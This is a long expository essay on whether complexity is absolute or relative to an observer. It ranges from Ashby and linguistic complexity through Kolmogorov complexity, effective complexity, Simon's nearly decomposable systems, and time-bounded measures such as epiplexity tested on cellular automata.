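# Absolute and relative complexity, and whether we overestimate how complex modern problems are

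## What it means to call something complex

People apply the word "complex" to brains, economies, tax codes and, lately, AI systems, usually meaning that the thing is hard to describe, predict, control or understand. They have long disagreed about whether complexity is a property of the thing itself or of the relation between the thing and whoever has to deal with it. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), took the second view in a 1973 paper, using a sheep's brain as his example. Improvisation Blog's *Does cybernetics understand complexity?* (2018) quotes the paper at length.

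Ashby concluded that complexity is "in the eye of the beholder", and that no other way of measuring it is workable. To a neurophysiologist the brain is a mass of fibres and enzymes, and a detailed description of it would take a long time to transmit. To a butcher it is simple, because he only has to tell it from about thirty other meats. Picking one item out of thirty takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of information, since five yes-or-no questions can separate up to 32 possibilities. A bicycle, which everybody calls simple, may hold a great deal of significant detail for an investigator who has no other clue to a crime.

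### Absolute and relative complexity

Absolute complexity is a property of the thing itself, the same for every observer. Relative complexity also depends on the observer, the tools available and the task. An observer here is any person, group or machine with limited knowledge, time and memory that describes, predicts or uses a system.

Linguists distinguish between absolute and relative complexity. Miestamo (2008), in *Grammatical complexity in a cross-linguistic perspective*, calls an approach absolute if it counts the parts of a language or measures the length of its description, and relative if it measures how difficult the language is for its users. Kwaza has 34 phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another) and Tauya has 18, so Kwaza has the more complex sound inventory in the absolute sense, regardless of who is learning it. Relative complexity depends on the user, so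 a claim about it has to specify which users it applies to. For example, redundant agreement, where a sentence marks the same grammatical information more than once, is hard for speakers and second-language learners but helps hearers and children learning their first language.

Miestamo would rather keep the word "complexity" for the absolute sense and call the relative sense cost or difficulty. He sees no way to combine the difficulties of speakers, hearers and learners into one general figure, and psycholinguists have not done nearly enough experiments to supply the figures. Wouter Kusters argues instead in *Complexity in linguistic theory, language learning and language change* that the relative notion is better.

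Miestamo's proposal still depends partly on the observer. As he acknowledges, the length of a description depends on the linguistic theory used to write it, so a comparison is fair only if the same theory is used for both languages. Counting parts involves a similar choice. In his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby imagined a family of five people and wondered whether to treat it as five parts, and therefore simple, or as a vast number of atoms, and therefore very complex. The describer has to choose, because nothing about the family determines which parts to count. Everybody who makes the same choice gets the same count, but this is a weaker kind of objectivity than the word "absolute" suggests.

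Both senses are still used, sometimes in the same paper. *Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a paper on charts and other visualizations, first defines complexity structurally, as a combination of variety among parts and dependency between them. It then allows that complexity can also depend on a viewer's perception, and treats a visualization's complexity as the difficulty of understanding it.

### Four things the word covers

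Underneath the absolute and relative senses there are at least four separate ideas:

- Many interacting parts. The mathematician Karoline Wiesner, in University of Bristol's *Using reason to define a complex system*, describes a complex system as many elements whose disordered interactions generate a robust order, with nothing in central control. A flock of birds that splits around a skyscraper and re-forms behind it is the standard sort of case.
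- A long description. The best-known measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.
- A high cost of solving. Computer scientists study this as computational complexity: how the least time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input.
- Difficulty of understanding. A person may have all the parts and all the data in view and still not see why the thing behaves as it does.

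These often go together, which is presumably why one word has served for all of them, but something can easily have one without the others. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, there is almost certainly no description of the list much shorter than the list itself, so by description length it is about as complex as a list of that size can be. Yet the tosses do not interact, there is no problem to solve, and nobody would learn anything about toss 401 by asking why toss 400 came up heads. Chu (2008), in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*, compares this with the output of a chaotic system, which can look just as disordered but has a description no longer than the equations that generate it.

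Listeners' judgments of musical complexity can conflict with description length. Bach's counterpoint has a reputation for complexity, but Improvisation Blog points out that Bach was laying further patterns over his chords, not adding disorder. Patterns make a shorter description possible. Random notes would need a longer description, and most listeners would hear them as noise.

A problem can also be short to describe but take a lot of work to solve. The travelling salesman problem, to find the shortest route through a set of cities, takes one sentence to state. Scientific American's *Talking to My Daughter Can Be Harder Than Learning Quantum Mechanics*, an opinion column on what makes tasks hard, gives the number of routes through 15 cities as 87 billion. This is the number of orders in which the other 14 cities can follow a fixed starting city, 14 × 13 × … × 1 (half as many if a route and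 its reverse count as one). A child can understand the problem and the brute-force method for solving it, but the amount of work makes it hard, at least for somebody who knows no better method.

The number of parts in a system is a poor guide to its complexity. A heap of sand has millions of grains, but hardly anyone calls it complex. Three bodies moving under gravity obey a law that physicists have known since Newton, yet there is no general formula for their motion of the kind that exists for two bodies.

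Showing that something is complex in one of these senses therefore does not show that it is complex in another, unless there is a reason to connect the two. For example, someone might argue that "this AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers, so nobody will ever understand it." The conclusion may be true, but the number of parts does not establish it. A cup of tea contains an enormous number of molecules, and people can still understand how it cools.

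### A relation with four places

The neurophysiologist and the butcher in Ashby's example differ both in what they know and in what they are trying to do. A neurophysiologist buying dinner has the same five-bit problem as the butcher. So the example does not show how much of the difference in complexity comes from the observer and how much from the task.

In his 1956 textbook, Ashby also took the observer's tools into account. He called a system "very large" if a particular observer, with particular resources and techniques, could not observe it completely, could not control it completely, or could not do the calculations needed to predict it completely; in his words, if "it beats him by its richness and complexity". His classic example was the nineteenth-century physicist who tried to work out the behaviour of a gas from Newtonian mechanics. The physicist had no practical way to record the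 state of every particle, or to do the calculations even with such a record. The sun and the earth, though massive, form a small system to an astronomer because they have only twelve degrees of freedom.

Together, the two texts imply that complexity depends on four things: the system, the observer, the observer's tools and the task. For example, a fresh sheep's brain on the counter is simple for an experienced butcher who has good light and needs to name the meat. Changing one of these four things at a time shows that each matters.

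- The system: replace the brain with a sausage of mixed offal, and the butcher can no longer name everything in it by looking.
- The observer: replace the butcher with a customer who has never seen offal, and the customer is reduced to guessing.
- The tools: turn off the light and hand the butcher thick gloves, and even an expert will struggle.
- The task: ask the butcher how the sheep used this brain to recognise its lamb, and the problem becomes one that has occupied neuroscientists for whole careers.

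What counts as the "system" is partly a choice. In a passage from the same textbook, reproduced in the blog post *ashby on object system and complexity* (2016), Ashby observed that a real pendulum has a length and a position but also a temperature, chemical impurities, a surface film of moisture and some bacterial contamination. Nobody studies all of these properties. For Ashby, a system is a list of variables that someone has picked for a purpose, so a physicist and a bacteriologist looking at the same pendulum are studying different systems.

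Complexity can be relative without being a matter of opinion. A car's speed is relative to a frame of reference, and the driver can still be wrong about it. Similarly, once all four places are filled, there is a fact about whether the observer can do the task, and the observer may misjudge it. Without such a fact, it would make no sense to claim that people overestimate complexity.

*On System Complexity* (Casti, 1985) goes further than Ashby, treating complexity as a property of the interaction between system and observer. It counts a system as simple if there are only a few significantly different ways of interacting with it. Casti's ballpoint pen is simple to him because all he can do with it is write. It is far more complex to a chemical engineer, who could analyse the plastic, the ink and the design of the tip. Yet Casti also maintains that the three-body problem is more complex in itself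 than any sequence of two-body problems, because no such sequence can be combined to solve it. This claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account, but it improves the account because some comparisons do seem to hold whoever makes them, and a purely relative view has to explain why.

Improvisation Blog raises a related objection to Ashby, that people agree about many distinctions and this agreement does not look accidental. The four-place relation can explain much of this agreement. People have similar brains, senses and instruments, and want similar things, so they will tend to find the same things complex. Complexity would then look like a property of the object until someone examined it with a different instrument.

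### Predicting, solving, verifying and understanding

In disputes about science and AI, the task is the part of a complexity claim that needs the most care. People tend to confuse four tasks, though a tool can do one without the others. Predicting is saying what a system will do. Solving a problem is producing an answer that meets its conditions. Verifying is showing that a result is correct. Understanding is grasping why something holds well enough to explain it, adapt it and foresee where it fails.

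In Ashby's example of a stock-breeder, the herd is "very large" in his sense because its genes are too many, and interact in too many ways, for the breeder to control in detail. Breeders nonetheless produced heavier cattle and woollier sheep long before anyone knew about genes. They could solve their problem to some extent with almost no understanding of why the solution worked. Similarly, people talk easily even though nobody can spell out all the rules they are following, which Scientific American describes using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension".

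The nineteenth-century physicist was in the opposite position. He knew the laws of motion and could explain why one particle rebounds from another as it does, but he could not predict where a given particle in the gas would be a minute later.

In the travelling salesman's problem, checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Finding a route through the 15 cities that is shorter than 1,000 kilometres may take a long search, but checking a route that somebody else has found takes only a few additions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the general point in a correction that Scientific American appended to its column, explaining that the class of problems known as NP consists of those whose "yes" answers a computer can verify efficiently, given a proof. The additions do not show that the route is the shortest of all, which is a much stronger claim, and a person can do them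 correctly without understanding how the route was found.

### No agreed definition, and two claims

Specialists have not agreed on one meaning of complexity. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2013), in *What is a Complex System?*, reviewed existing definitions and arrived at a set of conditions that they describe as qualitative and possibly not sufficient for complexity, even when all of them hold. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, notes their observation that each author in a 1999 special issue of *Science* on complex systems had picked different properties to define complexity. Ladyman and his colleagues also noticed that some proposed measures apply to the methods used, others to the data obtained, and others to the system itself. Two measures that apply to different things can disagree without either being mistaken.

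Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, conclude that complexity is a collection of features, so a single number can capture only one aspect of it. Chu is more pessimistic and thinks some notions of complexity exclude one another. By measures of description length, everything is complex to some degree, but for the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen a system is either complex or not, and it is complex only if no finite formalism can model all its aspects. No computer program, however large, is complex in Rosen's sense, so no AI model is either, although a model with billions of trained numbers presumably needs a very long description. Chu advises giving up "complexity" as a formal notion for the time being and studying well-understood stand-ins instead. That seems right, and for most purposes it means saying which sense of the word one intends.

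Two popular claims look different once we distinguish absolute from relative complexity. The first is that modern problems are less complex than they look, because people mistake the limits of their own tools and framing for a property of the problem. This is a claim about relative complexity, and it can be true of some problems and false of others. It also doesn't address any difficulty that would remain whatever tools people used.

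The second claim, that AI will exceed human comprehension, leaves most parts of the relation unspecified. It leaves open which people are meant, what instruments they have, and whether they are trying to predict an AI system, check its answers or understand them. It also does not distinguish the system's inner workings from the proofs, designs and programs it produces, though people might come to understand one without the other.

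## Complexity as the length of the shortest description

Claims like these would be easier to settle with a measure of complexity that did not depend on the observer. The best candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, introduce the idea with a puzzle about probability. A run of 100 heads is exactly as probable as any other particular result of 100 tosses of a fair coin, yet almost anyone who saw it would suspect the coin was biased. The equal probabilities cannot explain this suspicion, but 100 heads has a much shorter description than a typical result.

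The word "description" needs some restriction, or it leads to paradox. The phrase "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words" has only ten words, so if it defines an integer, that integer is definable in fewer than eleven words after all. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin avoided this by counting only descriptions that a computer can carry out. Choose a programming language and write its programs in bits. Then

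K(x) = the smallest |p| such that program p outputs x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits.

For example, the first million digits of pi and a million digits from rolls of a fair ten-sided die both look patternless. Each list takes about 3.3 million bits to write out, since a decimal digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits. But a program of a few hundred characters, say 3,000 bits, can calculate pi, with about 20 more bits to specify the number of digits. There is almost certainly no program that short for the die rolls. There are 10^1,000,000 possible lists and each program prints only one, so short programs can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Fewer than one list in a million has a program even 25 bits shorter than the list itself.

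### Why changing the language makes only a fixed difference

K depends on the programming language, which seems like the problem Miestamo had with linguistic theories. The argument for still calling K absolute is that the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as the two languages, and the proof goes as follows.

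1. Write a Python program that reads LISP programs and carries them out. Programmers call this an interpreter. Let its length be c bits.
2. Take any object x, and the shortest LISP program that prints it. The length of that program is K_LISP(x).
3. Put the interpreter in front of the LISP program. Together they make a Python program that prints x, and its length is K_LISP(x) + c.
4. The shortest Python program for x cannot be longer than this one, so K_Python(x) ≤ K_LISP(x) + c.
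5. Now swap the languages. With a LISP program of d bits that runs Python, K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Python(x) + d.
6. Let C be the larger of c and d. Then K_Python(x) and K_LISP(x) differ by at most C, for every x.

The proof works because we can write the interpreter before choosing x, so its length is the same whether x is a postcard or an encyclopedia. Each program must also specify which language the rest of it is in. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff number all the possible languages and start each program with e zeros followed by a one, where e is the number of its language. This prefix adds e + 1 bits, whatever x is.

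The theorem does not hold for every computer. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a universal machine that accepts programs only as strings of ones, so a 20-bit program might need a million ones. On such a machine, the difference grows with the length of the program. Ordinary programming languages don't have this problem.

Suppose each interpreter is 100,000 bits long. Switching languages could then raise the figure for pi by at most 100,000 bits and lower the figure for the die rolls by at most 100,000, so the gap between them, about 3.3 million bits, would hardly change. The argument may extend beyond programming languages. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any physical process. If this is right, no brain or machine can describe things in a way that is shorter than an ordinary programming language allows by more than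 a constant number of bits.

This is the strongest case for absolute complexity. In a 1965 paper that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constant "without explicit arbitrariness", but supposed that reasonable languages would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be, for practical purposes, a single number.

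### Short objects and made-to-measure languages

A difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for *War and Peace* but large for a short object. For example, we can choose a 100-bit string that looks like noise and modify Python so that the single bit 1 is a complete program that prints it, while every other program is a 0 followed by ordinary Python code. In this new language, the chosen string has a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of every other string rises by one bit. The invariance theorem still holds because a Python interpreter for the new language has to contain the 100 bits, which count towards the constant.

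Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe this trick as burying the complexity inside the machine. They point out that it can reverse a ranking, because if one string is simpler than another in some language, someone can construct a language in which it is more complex. The trick isn't limited to 100 bits, and if someone buried all of *War and Peace* in a language, the constant would run to millions of bits. The constant is fixed for any two languages, but *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) notes that it can be arbitrarily large. *LT^2C^2* (2013) treats the choice of machine as a fundamental problem when measuring the complexity of short sequences, although its effect is negligible for very long ones.

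The obvious reply is that only natural languages of computation should count, but it is hard to say what makes a language natural without appealing to taste. Delahaye and Zenil tried to find out by experiment. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols (a Turing machine is a standard minimal model of a computer), and all 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update based on their immediate neighbours. They then counted how often each short string came out, since a string that many programs print should have a low K. The strings 000 and 111 made up about 87% of the Turing machines' three-bit output, and 010 and 101 about 9%. When Delahaye and Zenil grouped each string with its mirror image and its complement (the string with zeros and ones exchanged), the order of the groups by frequency was the same for both kinds of machine.

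This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only three groups, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. Delahaye and Zenil also mention an example with four-bit strings. For now, K gives no observer-independent ranking of things that are short compared with an interpreter. Many things whose complexity people argue about are that short, such as a chess position or a clause in a contract.

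### Nobody can compute it

Even for long objects, no program can take x and return K(x). The proof adapts the paradox about ten words. Suppose such a program existed and was 50,000 bits long. With a few more instructions, it could go through all strings in order, shortest first, work out K for each, and print the first one whose K is more than a million. Such a string exists because there are too few short programs to print every string. The extra instructions might take 1,000 bits, so a program of 51,000 bits would print a string that no program of under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K were longer than a million bits, the threshold could be raised to a billion, which takes only about ten more bits to write.

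Running every short program to see what it prints is not a reliable way to find K, because some programs never stop and no general method can tell which (the halting problem). People can still approach K from above, lowering their estimate each time they find a shorter program for x. In practice they use compression software, and *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) names LZMA and BZIP2 as standard choices. Such software looks mainly for repetition, so it would compress the digits of pi no better than the die rolls. Someone who did not recognise pi in the file would conclude that it contained 3.3 million bits of noise.

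This matters for the claim that people overestimate complexity. A short program for an object proves that the object is simple, but there is no comparable way to prove that an object is complex, since, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff note, no computation yields a nontrivial lower bound on K. Long failure to find a short description is some evidence that none exists, but people would also fail if they were searching in the wrong way. K also puts no limit on how long the shortest program may take to run, so a short program is not necessarily useful.

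### Counting only the regularities

Another complaint about K is that it gives the die rolls the highest score. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed a measure closer to ordinary usage. An object's effective complexity is the length of "a highly compressed description of its regularities". To separate the regularities from the rest, Gell-Mann (2001), in *Simplicity and Complexity*, treats the object as one member of a set of possible objects that share its regularities but differ in their accidental features, with a probability for each member. The object can then be described in two parts, the set and the object's address within it. Only the description of the set counts towards effective complexity.

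For the die rolls, the set is "all lists of a million digits, equally probable". Describing that set takes only a few words, and the address takes up all 3.3 million bits, so the effective complexity is tiny. For the digits of pi, the set has one member and there is no address, so the effective complexity is the 3,000 bits of the program. The United States tax code, one of Gell-Mann's examples, has a far higher effective complexity than either because its regularities need a long description.

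He also gave an example of scientists misjudging complexity. When he was a graduate student, around 1950, the laws governing the energy levels of atomic nuclei seemed likely to be extremely complex. Physicists now believe that two simple theories, one for quarks and gluons and one for electromagnetism, yield those levels to an excellent approximation. The calculations were too long for computers in 2001 to handle properly. On this account, the energy levels have very little effective complexity, and they seemed complex to physicists because the calculation is so long.

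The measure's weak point is that it depends on separating regularities from accidents. Gell-Mann liked to illustrate his lectures with three neckties whose patterns took more and more words to describe, and he ignored any soup stains. He admitted that to a dry cleaner, the stains may be the regularity that matters and the pattern may be incidental. The dry cleaner is in much the same position as Ashby's butcher. Somebody has to choose the coarse-graining, which means deciding which few summary quantities to keep and what detail to drop. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) gives a scientific example, in which researchers disagree about whether the fine-structure constant (a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) is one of the regularities in a string of data. A researcher who counts it as one will tend to find a higher effective complexity than colleagues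 who treat it as unimportant and random.

Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested a rule for choosing the set without an observer, which *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) describes. The rule adds the length of the set's description to the set's entropy, which is roughly the average length of an address. Among the sets with the smallest total, it selects the one with the shortest description. This does not give the results they wanted. "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" they wrote, in a passage that *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) quotes. That paper supports the remark with a theorem that if a process has statistics that do not change over time, the effective complexity of a typical string from it (in a version the paper calls coarse) grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of the string's length.

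Without constraints from an observer, nearly everything in a large class of objects counts as simple under this measure. To get values that match ordinary usage, Gell-Mann and Lloyd added constraints representing what the observer already knows or cares about. Wiesner and Ladyman report that Gell-Mann and Lloyd themselves called the measure subjective for this reason.

### Recipes, blueprints and nearly separable parts

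Herbert Simon had already argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that how complex a structure is "depends critically upon the way in which we describe it". Simon, who worked on organisations and human problem solving, was more interested in how people find a short description than in the shortest possible one. He distinguished between state descriptions, which identify a thing, and process descriptions, which give instructions for producing it. For example, a circle can be described as all the points at the same distance from a given point, which is a state description, or by the process of fixing one arm of a compass and rotating the other.

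A state description can be very long even when a process description of the same thing is short. A table of the speeds of a ball rolling down a slope, measured at equal intervals, might begin 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and continue for pages. The process description is to start at 1 and keep adding 2. Both describe the same motion, but a person who has only the table may well think it more complex than it is. Simon thought that much of science consists of going from state descriptions to process descriptions, or, as he put it, finding the recipe when given the blueprint.

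Repetition allows shorter descriptions too, as long as there is a notation for it. Simon printed a square of 64 letters made up of four small blocks, each appearing four times. He named each block, combined the names into two larger blocks, and built the square out of those. The description took seven definitions of five symbols each, or 35 symbols. If a structure has no redundancy, no description of it is simpler than the structure itself.

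His other argument was about why large systems can be described at all. Suppose a building has perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperature has evened out within each room but still differs between rooms. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Following the slow change between rooms takes only one thermometer per room. With 100 rooms of ten cubicles each, that means 100 readings instead of 1,000, with little of importance lost.

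Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. Very few imaginable systems are like this, but he thought a great many real ones are. For example, the price of a commodity depends mostly on the prices and quantities of a few others, although consumer spending is an exception because it is strongly linked to most of the economy.

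Simon explained why such systems are common with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then combines these in tens. Tempus uses no subassemblies, so his unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the phone rings. Simon roughly calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. He did not take this figure seriously as an estimate for biology, but he used the story to argue that complex things with stable intermediate stages have time to evolve and that others mostly do not.

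If Simon is right, the simplicity of our descriptions comes partly from the world and partly from us. But he also cautioned that complex systems without nearly separable parts might largely escape our notice and understanding, because following them would take more memory and calculation than we have. The systems people have managed to describe are therefore a biased sample, and success in describing them is weaker evidence than it seems that the rest will also turn out to be simple.

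### Whether complexity is an illusion

Simon assumed that there are parts to count. Gershenson, in *Complex Philosophy*, doubts that parts have a lowest level, and concludes that complexity is always relative to the level at which one starts. Michael Timothy Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, goes further and argues that every behaviour can take an equally simple form without an abstraction layer, his term for whatever interprets or represents the world. If he is right, there is no objective complexity for K or any other measure to approximate.

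His argument starts from a set of states that the world could be in. Any set of these states counts as a "program", which works like a word that is true in exactly those states. An abstraction layer's vocabulary is a selection of these words. A statement is a collection of words that can be true together, and its complexity is the number of words in it.

Suppose a vocabulary for describing the roll of a six-sided die has one word for "even" and another for "more than three". Saying that the roll is both even and more than three, and therefore 4 or 6, takes two words. If the vocabulary also had a word for "four or six", it would take only one. There are 64 possible sets of faces, and a vocabulary with a word for each set can express any statement about the roll in one word. Bennett equates the absence of abstraction with this complete vocabulary, and so concludes that without abstraction every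 behaviour has a complexity of 1.

The proof as printed has a small flaw. Bennett defines two statements as equivalent if exactly the same larger statements contain them. "Even, more than three" and "four or six" fail that test because they use different words, but the argument needs statements to count as equivalent when they are true in the same states. The rest of this discussion uses that second definition, which is a natural repair.

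A more serious question is whether every word should count as equally long. Picking one word out of 64 takes six bits, and with n states it takes n bits, which is enough to mark each state as in or out. So if every word is given this same length, Bennett's behaviours are still equally complex but no longer simple, because each description is as long as a complete table. The descriptions were short only because the dictionary was left out of the count, as it was with the one-bit command that printed 100 bits. Kolmogorov's measure counts the dictionary as part of the interpreter. Under that measure, on a die with a million faces, "even" has a short program, while a randomly chosen set of faces almost certainly has none.

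Bennett could answer that measuring complexity by the length of a program reintroduces an interpreter. He would be right that complexity does not exist prior to every language, since it is hard to see how a description could have a length without a language to write it in. But the invariance theorem establishes only that ordinary languages agree to within a constant. If the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true, the limits on possible languages are facts about the world and not about any particular observer.

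Bennett also has to explain why simpler theories tend to predict better if their simplicity is an artefact. He thinks the real cause is what he calls weakness. A weak rule excludes little, so it is likely to hold in new cases. In his earlier experiments, choosing the weakest rule that fitted the data improved generalisation by 110 to 500% over choosing the simplest. He argues that real vocabularies are finite, and that engineers and natural selection both favour vocabularies in which weak rules can be stated briefly. Simplicity then correlates with success because something else lies behind both, just as riding in an ambulance correlates with dying. His proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks are equally probable. He defends this by saying that the environment makes no value judgements, but a world without values may still present some tasks far more often than others.

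If engineering and natural selection favour some vocabularies over others, as this explanation holds, then some vocabularies are better than others regardless of anyone's opinion. In Simon's building, averaging the temperatures of the ten cubicles in each room gives 100 numbers from which one can predict the next few days. Averaging ten cubicles from ten different rooms also gives 100 numbers, but they are nearly useless for prediction because walls separate the cubicles in each group. This remains true even if an observer prefers the second grouping and has a single word for each group.

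The data can sometimes reveal the right grouping. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* describes a technique called the ε-machine, which puts two past histories in the same class if they give the same forecast of the future. These classes are the smallest summary of the past that keeps everything useful for prediction. The technique determines the classes, but someone still has to choose what to record and forecast, such as temperatures. A tenant looking for the draughty cubicle needs the temperature differences that the room average discards.

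## Complexity for observers with limited time and instruments

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long the shortest program takes to run or how anyone would find it. Both matter to real observers, who have limited time. The clearest example is a cryptographic generator, a program that expands a short secret number, called the seed, into a long stream of bits.

A pseudorandom generator can turn the results of 256 fair coin tosses, called the seed, into a much longer string of bits. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key, and joins the encrypted numbers together. If each encrypted number is 128 bits long, 62.5 million of them fill a gigabyte, which is eight billion bits. A laptop can generate that many in seconds.

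The resulting file has a very short description. If the generator's program is 10,000 bits long, then the program, the seed and the length of the file together take fewer than 10,500 bits. Somebody who receives the file without the seed has no known practical way to find this description. They could try every seed, but there are 2^256 of them, or about 10^77. A machine that tried a billion billion seeds every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. To any observer with feasible computing power but without the seed, the file looks like a record of eight billion coin tosses.

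*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a secure generator. No test running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish the generator's output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such test can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, although modern cryptography depends on them. The definition describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it guarantees nothing about 256-bit seeds in particular. People trust a particular generator because cryptographers have tried to break it and failed.

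Limiting the shortest program's running time does not change the result, because the generator is fast. Recovering the seed from the file takes a long time. A measure suited to a limited observer therefore has to count the file as random, even though a short, fast program produces it.

### Learnable structure and apparent noise

Finzi and colleagues propose two quantities to describe data as seen by an observer with limited time. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure in the data that the observer can learn. Time-bounded entropy is how much of the data still looks like noise to the observer.

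They represent the observer's knowledge as a model, a program that can draw samples and can also assign a probability to any possible string of data, in both cases within a time limit T. The best model, P*, is the one that gives the shortest total description:

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], among programs that run within T

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

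Here X is the data, treated as a random draw from some source, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over possible draws. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to record what happened, given the model. For example, if the model gave an outcome a probability of one in eight, recording that outcome takes three bits.

Suppose the data are a million tosses of a coin that lands heads three times out of four. A model that treats the coin as fair needs a million bits to record the results. A model that includes the bias needs a slightly longer program but only about 811,000 bits for the record. Since nothing else about the tosses is predictable, any further detail would lengthen the program by more than it shortened the record. The epiplexity is therefore tiny, and the time-bounded entropy is about 811,000 bits.

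Finzi and colleagues prove that when a secure generator expands a random seed into n bits, the output has time-bounded entropy of almost n and almost constant epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. For such an observer, the gigabyte contains about eight billion bits of noise and almost no structure. Shannon entropy, the ordinary measure of unpredictability, sets no limit on the observer's time, and by that measure the gigabyte has only 256 bits.

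The proof requires a random seed, so that the model has to work for all seeds. If X were one particular file, a program with the right seed written into it would also be allowed, and it would be the best model, with fewer than 10,500 bits of structure and no noise. The formula limits the time for running a model but not the time for finding it. Averaging over seeds represents the observer's ignorance.

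### Three simple rules and a trained network

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the two quantities by training neural networks. In their simpler method, they plot the network's prediction error, in bits, against the amount of training data, and measure the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small for pure noise, where the error never falls, and for an easy pattern, where it falls at once. It is large when the error falls steadily for a long time. In a stricter method, they count the bits needed to train a second network to imitate the first. This usually gives figures several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order by how much structure they have.

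Finzi and colleagues tried this on elementary cellular automata, the rows of cells that Delahaye and Zenil also used. A cell's next state depends on which of eight on-off patterns it forms with its two neighbours, so eight bits specify a rule. They ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the final row from the starting row. They then estimated both quantities for 100 million cells of each rule's output.

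- Rule 15 produced little structure and little noise. Under this rule, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the starting pattern has simply moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly.
- Rule 30 produced a great deal of noise and no measurable structure. The networks made no progress.
- Rule 54 produced a moderate amount of noise and a lot of structure. The networks kept improving as they received more computing power.

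The programs that generate these three datasets differ in only eight bits, so Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes them. The networks' results match what most people would say if they saw pictures of the patterns.

However, these results describe a narrower kind of observer than the formula does. Running a rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, which is far less work than training a network. A programmer who knew the rule could write a short program that predicted every final row. Under the formula, such a program would be the best model for each of the three rules, leaving little structure and almost no noise. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one type of network as a source of error and expect it to matter little in most cases, but here it largely determines the results. They also allow for a version of the definition restricted to models that a given training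 method can reach, which fits these results better. Under that version, Rule 30 is noise to a network that has to produce its answer without working through the steps.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They ran rule 54 for 64 steps and trained some networks to predict the final row directly, and others to write out every fourth row along the way. For the direct networks, epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, writing out the rows became the better method, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, so the same data became simpler. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that the direct networks were learning a growing list of moving shapes and what happens when they collide, and that the others had learned the rule itself.

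Finzi and colleagues illustrate the idea with Conway's Game of Life, though they did not run an experiment on it. The game is played on a grid of square cells, each with eight neighbours. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce blocks that never change, shapes that blink, and "gliders" that travel across the grid. An observer with enough time can predict a distant future state by applying the rules repeatedly. An observer without enough time does better to learn the shapes, their speeds and the results of their collisions, which takes a much longer description than the rules. Finzi and colleagues call a system emergent when an observer with much more time than another needs about the same amount of structure to predict a single step, but the difference in the structure they need grows without limit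 when they predict many steps. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

The rules of chess similarly fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could find perfect moves by searching every line of play, but this would take an impossible amount of time. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needs a much longer description, a network with tens of millions of adjustable numbers, because it does not have time for the full search.

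### The order of the data

The order of two pieces of information can greatly affect how much they contain together for an observer with limited time, though it makes no real difference for one with unlimited time. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is believed to be very hard. Finzi and colleagues found a similar difference using only eight steps of rule 30. Networks predicted the later row from the earlier one as well as theory allows, but fell short of the theoretical limit when predicting the earlier row from the later one.

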